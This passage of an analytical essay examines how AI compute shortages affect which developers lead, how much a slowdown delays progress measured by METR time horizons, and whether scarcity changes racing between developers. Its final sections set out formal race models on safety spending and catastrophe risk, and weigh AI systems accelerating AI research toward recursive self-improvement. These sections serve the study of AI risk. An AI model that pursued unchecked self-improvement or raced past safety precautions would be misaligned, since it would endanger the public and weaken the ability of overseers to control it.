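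A developer that owns its chips can't lose them this way. That advantage would matter a great deal in a worse shortage, but it hasn't mattered much so far, because suppliers have earned more by renting capacity to Anthropic than they apparently expected to earn by keeping it.

### Where money was not enough

The richest companies don't always have the best models. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, but in November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepMind didn't have a large lead in the compute it could actually use, so the ranking mainly shows that owning compute is a poor guide to a developer's position. Google was also not far behind. In late October, another Gemini 4 model, available only to selected users, had ranked first on the same index.

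Meta is a better counterexample. Its AI lab used about 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic used about 1.2 million. These estimates are uncertain, and Meta's lab may have had more. Yet Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of the gap is an artifact of the comparison, because the score leaves out Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and Anthropic expanded quickly during 2026. Still, Meta didn't produce similar models despite having similar compute and spending heavily on researchers.

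xAI's case points the same way. It had built its data centers faster than anyone else, and Colossus 1 alone held about half of the compute that it was using at the end of 2025. Then it leased the whole site to a competitor. Musk explained that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Training was never the only use for the chips, though, and a company with as many paying users as Anthropic would have needed Colossus 1 to serve them. Renting has since become a large business for SpaceX. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

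The lease supports part of the capital argument, since the compute went to the company willing to pay the most. But Anthropic, which had neither the most chips nor the richest owner, could pay because customers wanted its models and lenders expected that demand to last. A developer with weaker models can buy more compute, as Meta and xAI did, and still have trouble using it to win customers.

Developers with little compute have also stayed close to the frontier. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The gap was similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, whose companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute.

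A four-month lag shows that a developer can follow the leaders without matching their spending. Followers know which approaches worked, so they can skip many of the experiments that take most of a leader's research compute. The lag doesn't show that they could take the lead with the same resources, or serve as many users. It had also grown slightly since October 2025, which may be because scarcity is starting to hurt smaller developers, though one small change could have many causes. As the leaders grow, they would have to outbid other users for capacity, including companies that run open-weight models, so higher rents should affect those companies early.

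### Has the field become smaller?

All five leading American developers were still training frontier models in 2026, so scarcity has not yet forced any of them out. SpaceXAI came closest to leaving when it gave up Colossus 1, but it was already training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. It planned to expand that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the compute the company used at the end of 2025.

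Compute was also fairly evenly divided among the five. Their estimated use scores about 2,200 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the measure of concentration used earlier for chip suppliers, which is equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized developers out of a maximum of 5. The score describes the end of 2025, before the shortage, and leaves out everyone outside the top five. If Anthropic and OpenAI both reach the 5–6 GW that some forecasters expect by the end of 2026, they will probably have pulled ahead of Meta and SpaceXAI.

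The effect on newcomers is probably larger, but it is harder to observe because a company that can't get compute may never try to build a frontier model. By a rough calculation, renting as much compute as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $11 billion a year at $2 per hour for each H100-equivalent, and a 40% increase in rents would add more than $4 billion. An established developer can cover some of this cost with revenue from customers, while a newcomer has to raise it all before it has a product. The newcomer would also have to keep up with its rivals' growing spending. OpenAI, for example, planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before.

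New developers may also soon have fewer places to rent compute. iNews24 cites a report in The Information that some industry executives expect the number of neoclouds to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten. The forecast may be too gloomy because it was made during a market slump. But if it is even roughly right, new developers will have to rent more of their compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX, which all develop their own models.

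## If computing capacity grows more slowly, how much does AI progress slow?

Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, slower construction must slow the growth of their compute too. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from compute and how easily developers can replace compute with better methods or more research labor.

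### Epoch AI's lead-time forecast

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly because bigger projects take longer. Investors can't tell what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. Epoch AI therefore expected them to expand in steps of perhaps ten times, and to see what each step earned before paying for the next. Larger steps also run into slower kinds of construction:

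| Developer's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

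Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

That five-year shift is a loose estimate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets five years because it lets the delays accumulate as the scale grows. In its caveats, Epoch AI also gives a delay of eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says the true figure could be four months.

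OpenAI has grown faster than this forecast implied, though the published growth rates measure different things. The 2.2-fold rate is for spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, but that estimate is in H100-equivalents, so it also reflects better chips. The two rates would match only if each dollar bought about 1.8 times as much compute as the year before. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's plan to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026. If the value of its compute stock also tripled every year from mid-2025, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029, earlier than the date Epoch AI calculated without any added delay.

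Epoch AI was more right about construction than about investors. Lead times lengthened, as the waits for turbines and memory show. But investors didn't wait for each step to pay off, as is clear from Anthropic's long-term commitments. Developers who order years ahead can wait for several steps at once instead of one after another. They can also cancel some of those orders, so a version of Epoch AI's argument could still prove right if revenue disappoints.

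The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that shortages of power and chips were unlikely to stop the growth of training compute before 2030. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, because growth can slow from quadrupling to doubling each year without stopping. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share of their chips. OpenAI had room to do this because most of its research compute went to other work, but it would then have fewer chips for experiments.

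### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Estimating the effect of a slowdown requires a measure of AI progress. The most widely used is the time horizon from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR times skilled people on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

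A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

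METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, gives almost the same doubling time for the whole period, 196.5 days. The doubling time for recent models is much shorter, at 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

### From compute to longer tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive from this measure the rule that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. "Half as fast" refers to the exponential rate, so something that quadrupled every year would instead double every year.

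Their derivation starts from two assumptions. One is that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given result, efficiency doubles, and a developer gets the same benefit as from twice as many chips. It follows that

growth in horizon = *e* × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

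where *e* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%.

The other assumption is that efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute, and that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out:

growth in efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute stayed constant, efficiency would grow more and more slowly because the bottom of the fraction would keep rising. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency growth settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at current growth rates, half of the remaining gap between efficiency's growth rate and that steady rate closes within months.

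If developers also keep the split between training and experiments roughly constant, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, and the two equations combine into

growth in horizon = *e* × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so *e* must have been roughly constant. The multiplier on growth in compute is therefore a fixed number, which gives the rule.

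The researchers estimate *e* at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much training compute by itself would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times as much experimental compute would eventually make algorithms about nine times as efficient. Both increases together would make the horizon 7.7 times as long. Measured in doublings of the horizon, just over half of the benefit of compute therefore comes from training, and the rest comes from the better algorithms that experiments produce.

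### How well does the rule hold up?

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *e* is constant in two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were built with nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, the rule predicts a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both. A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within each group (R² = 0.906).

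The line flattened a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same data, which left the largest with less data than ideal for its size. After the researchers adjusted for this, the R² rose to 0.949. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the sample included only two model families. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

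The test doesn't examine the more doubtful assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Comparing finished models shows only the effect of training compute. The historical data don't settle the question either. Compute and the number of researchers both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so a model in which labor drove algorithmic progress could fit the same trend.

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that a model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers make more of the progress toward them after growth has slowed. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, delays would be longer still, and even a one-week horizon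 would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

Progress since then has made these dates doubtful. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A month of work is about 167 hours, or five doublings from there. If the horizon doubled every 196.5 days, the old pace, models would reach a month in mid-2028. If it doubled every 88.6 days, they would get there in early 2027, before OpenAI expected its spending growth to slow, so that slowdown wouldn't delay them.

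### What a year of slower growth would cost

A horizon that doubles every seven months doubles about 1.71 times a year. If compute grows half as fast for one year, the rule gives half as many doublings that year, or 0.86 fewer. Making up the difference takes six months once growth recovers, so every later milestone arrives six months late.

With METR's 88.6-day doubling time, the horizon doubles about 4.1 times a year, and the same slowdown removes 2.1 doublings. The delay is still six months, because half of a year's progress always takes six months to make up. But the gap in capability at the end of the year is much larger. The horizon would be only 24% as long as it would have been without the slowdown, compared with about 55% under the longer doubling time.

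Under the same rule, a single late site matters little. If going without Project Jupiter set OpenAI's compute growth back by a little over a month, its models would also be delayed by about a month, or less if OpenAI rented replacement capacity.

But the shorter doubling time also casts doubt on the rule. The horizon has grown more than twice as fast since 2024 as it did over the whole period since 2019, while OpenAI's compute has grown only a little faster than before, roughly fourfold a year instead of just over threefold. Unless the measure is misleading, some of the additional progress must have come from something other than compute. Suppose compute still accounts for the old rate of progress and the rest doesn't depend on it. Halving compute growth for a year would then mean 0.93 fewer doublings of the horizon, which would take less than three months to make up at the current pace.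 That assumption is extreme, so on these figures the true delay is probably between three and six months.

Part of the acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which would have made progress look faster. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the acceleration, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, and those two points alone imply a doubling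 time of less than four months.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though individual horizons could be wrong by more than a factor of two. The analyst couldn't test for the possible bias that METR may have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks. A more basic problem is that METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A slowdown at the frontier could therefore be hard to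 detect for some time.

### Ways to do without more compute

A developer that is short of compute can shift some from serving customers to research. Suppose OpenAI's total compute doubles in a year instead of quadrupling, and it raises the share for research from 50%, as in 2025, to 60%. Its research compute then grows 2.4-fold. The shift makes up about a quarter of the shortfall and cuts the delay from six months to about four and a half. To make up the whole shortfall, OpenAI would have to stop serving customers. A developer can also make each shift only once, and it gives up revenue that would have paid for future compute.

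Better algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it already has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. One is a threefold gain per year for pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Two others, which cover the whole development process, are 3.5-fold and tenfold. The 3.5-fold estimate comes from Whitfill and colleagues, and its confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. If the higher estimates are right, compute accounts for less of past progress than most people assume, but we still don't know whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute.

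When compute is scarce, researchers have a stronger reason to look for efficient methods, and they keep the methods they already have. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress also slows only gradually after growth in experimental compute slows, so a short interruption would slow progress less than the rule suggests. The effects of a long interruption are harder to avoid because testing new methods takes compute.

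Many improvements also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods have improved by about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability depends on training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency overtakes training compute, further discoveries don't raise capability until the developer can train a bigger model. The real relationship is surely less strict, but to the extent that the pattern holds, better algorithms depend on more compute and can't fully replace it.

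Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves compute mainly for followers. It can bring a smaller developer close to the frontier with relatively little compute, but someone has to train the stronger model first. Leaders can benefit indirectly by distilling a large model into a smaller one that takes less compute to serve, which frees chips for research. When compute is short, distillation therefore probably helps followers keep up more than it advances the frontier.

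### AI that does AI research

The rule leaves out research labor. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments limit algorithmic progress and that additional researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. They say this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips.

In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model. They give labor about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute one-third, and assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast, because hiring is too slow to make up for the missing chips.

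AI labor can grow much faster than human staff. If research labor grew tenfold in a year while compute would normally grow fourfold, then by the same formula, halving compute growth would slow progress by only 28%, a delay of a little over three months. If labor has only a third of the weight, progress would slow by 38%, a delay of about four and a half months. Both calculations leave out AI labor's own dependence on chips. A shortage that slows the growth of experimental compute would probably also slow the growth of AI labor, so the real delay would be longer.

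The best evidence on AI labor comes from Anthropic. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (a central estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a part in late 2025.

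*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. If METR is right, the rule has already failed at one leading developer, because under the rule progress speeds up only when compute does. Experimental compute might still be part of the explanation, since Anthropic's spending on compute was growing rapidly and some of it may have gone to experiments.

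The finding has other weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR took no payment for the work, but it used free access to Anthropic's models.

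Even if the doubling is real, it doesn't mean that labor easily replaces compute. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers must be working in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Algorithms are only one source of progress, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Discovering them takes both experiments and labor. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't speed up, labor must increase by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the increase needed by now is probably about tenfold.

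Anthropic's employees informally report a similar gain of about twelvefold. This only weakly supports Cotra's calculation, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and weighting labor and compute equally is a simplification. But if she is roughly right, ten times as much labor has only doubled the pace of progress, so a developer would need a great deal of extra labor to make up for missing compute.

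### Could progress speed up without more chips?

Physical bottlenecks might stop mattering much if AI labor improved fast enough, because each better model would speed up research on the next one, and progress could accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback must be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. From historical data, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency eventually grows roughly in proportion to research effort, and that raising a model's score by one point requires about 15% more efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

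The researchers estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold increase in productivity by the time Claude models had gained 16 points over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9% compounded 16 times is about fourfold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain would be even further below the threshold. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models become more useful. If the later report of a twelvefold increase is comparable, productivity tripled in a few months, and the gain would have passed 15% a point if the models improved by less than about eight points in that time. Self-reports are a poor basis for such a precise comparison, but they suggest the threshold may be close.

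Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might automate its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's assessment rules out the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, on which faster growth in labor makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Progress roughly doubled when labor grew faster, even though growth in compute did not speed up. But he thinks compute could become the limit later, which he always considered more plausible. He also notes that some of the recent acceleration came from new training methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Those gains may not continue.

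METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no strong diminishing returns. METR's assessment covers roughly the period for which Anthropic has already secured its compute. It is weaker evidence about 2028 or 2029, when shortages of power or chips might hold back growth for every developer. For now, the evidence from Anthropic suggests that a modest slowdown in compute growth would delay the leaders by less than the six months that Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives for each year of halved growth. A slowdown lasting several years could delay them longer, because developers would run out of chips to move to research and might reach the point where new algorithms need larger training runs.

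### Telling a shortage of compute from a shortage of labor

Developers could settle much of this with an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling compute helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would be the tighter limit. If neither helped much alone but both together helped a lot, the two would be poor substitutes, and a compute shortage would waste much of the new AI labor.

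Spending offers a rougher guide, since a sensible developer buys more of whatever speeds up its research most for the money. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference, meaning AI models writing code for its own researchers, had grown 100-fold in six months. This is strong evidence that OpenAI finds AI labor valuable, but the share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, so experiments and training may still have used most of the chips. Developers don't publish the full breakdown. An earlier attempt to use changes in the relative prices of labor and experimental compute to measure how well labor replaces compute was inconclusive.

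Delays at individual developers could help show whether compute or AI labor limits progress more. Anthropic's models kept improving quickly through the compute shortage of spring 2026, but the company may have limited customers' usage to preserve compute for its researchers. A clearer test would be a developer whose research compute grew much more slowly than planned while its use of AI labor kept rising. If its models fell behind by about as many months as its research compute did, compute would be the tighter limit. If its models kept pace with its rivals', AI labor would be making up for the missing compute.

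## Does scarcity make developers compete less intensely?

A shortage that delays every developer by the same amount gives none of them a reason to be more careful. But shortages rarely affect everyone equally. They can push some developers out of the race or further behind, and they leave every developer with less compute to divide between speed and safety. Hardly anyone has measured how shortages affect safety, so most of the argument relies on formal models.

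### Rivals, gaps and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0.

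The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so skill usually decides the race when μ is 10, and recklessness decides it when μ is close to 0.

The logic is easiest to follow when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the most capable team is ahead of the next by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

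*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is half a point ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. For μ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
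| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10, the probability of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

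When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects safety, so a shortage that drives out the developer in fifth place has no effect on it. A shortage makes the leader safer if it holds back the developer in second place, but makes the race more dangerous if it holds back the leader, unless the leader falls so far behind that another developer has a clear lead.

### Dividing scarce compute

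The teams in that model have no budget, so it can't show what happens when each developer has less compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Safety work makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, but delays its arrival.

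If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of them into speed rather than safety. A firm that shifts resources from safety to speed raises its own chance of winning by lowering its rivals' chances, and it can gain more when it has many rivals because their combined chance of winning is larger. A chip shortage fits the assumption of a fixed total fairly well, because when one developer drops out, the others can buy the chips it would have used.

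Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, a catastrophe is so likely that firms expect to lose on average, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, reports Dziuda's explanation that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe will hurt a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

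Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety, according to UChicago Harris, because developers can devote more to it alongside capability. It follows that extra resources raise the risk when there are many firms. A shortage would therefore delay AGI in both cases, but make it more dangerous if there are few firms and less dangerous if there are many.

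Impatience is one mechanism that would produce this reversal. A firm that expects to benefit from AGI wants it soon, even without rivals. If the firm has plenty of resources, AGI is already close, so it gains little by hurrying and can put more effort into safety. A firm that expects AGI to be harmful on average would like to postpone it. But if every firm has plenty of resources, AGI will come soon whatever any one firm does, so a firm achieves less by holding back.

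Nobody knows whether today's five leading developers are above or below the critical number, because it depends on how they value the prize and the catastrophe. Some of their leaders warn of extreme danger while investing billions. Firms above the critical number would behave this way, but so would a firm that thought AGI was risky and still worth having.

### A toy example

A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how a smaller budget and a smaller field can pull in opposite directions. Each of *n* firms has compute *R* and spends *s* of it on speed. Its payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its AI is safe:

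payoff = (*s* ÷ everyone's spending on speed) × (*R* − *s*)/*K*

Here *K* is the compute that full safety needs, and *R* − *s* is at most *K*. A firm that spends slightly more on speed is more likely to win but less likely to have a safe AI. In equilibrium, where no firm can do better by changing its own split, the percentage gain in one equals the percentage loss in the other. For identical firms, this means

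(1/*s*) × (1 − 1/*n*) = 1/(*R* − *s*), so *s* = *R*(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)

Two firms each spend 33% of their compute on speed, and five firms each spend 44%. If *K* is 100, the results are:

| Firms | Compute per firm | Spent on speed | Spent on safety | Chance the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60% |
| 5 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 45 | 15 | 30 | 30% |
| 5 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 25% |

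Halving every firm's compute doesn't change the share that goes to speed, so they compete as intensely as before, but it does halve their safety effort.

The result changes if the shortage drives firms out and the survivors take over their compute. Five firms with 90 units each have 450 in total, and a shortage that halves the supply leaves 225. If all five stay, the chance of a safe outcome falls from 50% to 25%. If three remain, each has 75 units and the chance is 45%. If two remain, each has 112.5 units and the chance is 75%. In this example, a shortage improves safety only if it drives out most of the firms. All five leading American developers were still training frontier models in 2026.

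The most pessimistic rows of the table depend on treating safety work as a one-time effort. If the firms need a fixed amount of speed work to reach AGI, halving their compute doubles the time they take, so doing safety work at half the rate still adds up to the original amount. Whether a shortage reduces safety then depends on whether safety work accumulates and whether developers keep doing it during a delay.

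Because the example also leaves out impatience, a firm's budget doesn't affect how it divides its compute, whereas in the Chicago model it does. The example also omits safety work that needs people more than chips, and the harm a firm suffers from a rival's disaster. It has no customers either, although Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the 2026 shortage by limiting what customers could use.

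Another simplification is that *K* is fixed, when a more capable model may need more safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow for this in a model of compute prices:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how strongly extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance improves. For identical firms, more expensive compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

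Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a shortage halves both kinds of compute. If θ is 1.5, safety improves by about 19%, because the models become less capable and therefore easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, safety falls by about 16%, because the loss of safety compute outweighs the benefit of less capable models.

θ probably differs between kinds of safety. It is low where customers will pay only for safe products, as with self-driving cars. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws a related distinction for AI. It argues that fierce competition should make firms invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. It cites as evidence a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

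### Does a shared disaster restrain anyone?

If fear of disaster already kept developers from rushing, a shortage would have less to add. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. Tan's model comes from real options theory, which values the right to delay an investment. Two rivals decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If the AGI is safe, the second rival gets a share *S* of its value and the first gets the rest. If not, both lose *D*:

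first to deploy = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A rival faces the same expected loss from a disaster whether it goes first or second, so going first is better once *V* exceeds *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)π], however bad the disaster would be. But deployment is profitable on average only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because rivals there rush to deploy something they expect to lose from.

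For example, if *I* is 10, *S* is 0.1, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100, the rivals deploy once *V* reaches about 16, although deployment loses money on average until *V* reaches about 42. If the disaster becomes twice as costly, the break-even point rises to 69, but the rivals still deploy at 16.

If a shortage raised the cost of deployment from 10 to 15, the thresholds would be about 23 and 49. The rivals would deploy later, but the suicide region would be almost as wide. If the shortage instead delayed both rivals long enough for safety research to raise π to 0.9, the thresholds would be about 14 and 25. The suicide region would shrink by more than half, even though both rivals would be slightly more eager to deploy first. Tan adds that a developer who believes its own precautions are better than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which gets stronger as the possible disaster gets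 worse.

The weak point in Tan's argument is its assumption that if one rival waits, the other deploys immediately at the same level of risk. If one rival's waiting led the other to wait too, the risk would fall and the two disaster terms would no longer cancel.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this response. In its model, two firms observe each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader runs ahead to a chosen distance, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

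In this model, fear of disaster restrains rivals if each can see and respond to what the other does. A shortage could help if it lowered the firms' top speed while safety research continued at its old rate. This would have roughly the same effect as faster safety progress, which favors restraint. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, because racing can remain stable even when safety advances at nearly the firms' top speed.

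Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition adds to speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through it in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that each lab chooses to put half of its compute into capability research.

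The model, which assumes that compute doubles every six months, is still useful for comparing the sizes of effects. If compute doubled only every twelve months and the labs kept the same research share, then under Gan's equations the period would lengthen from 18 months to about 22 or 23. Those extra four or five months are less than a tenth of what the common rule would add. A shortage of this size slows the labs somewhat but removes little of the pressure to hurry.

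Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, if the industry's total danger doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.
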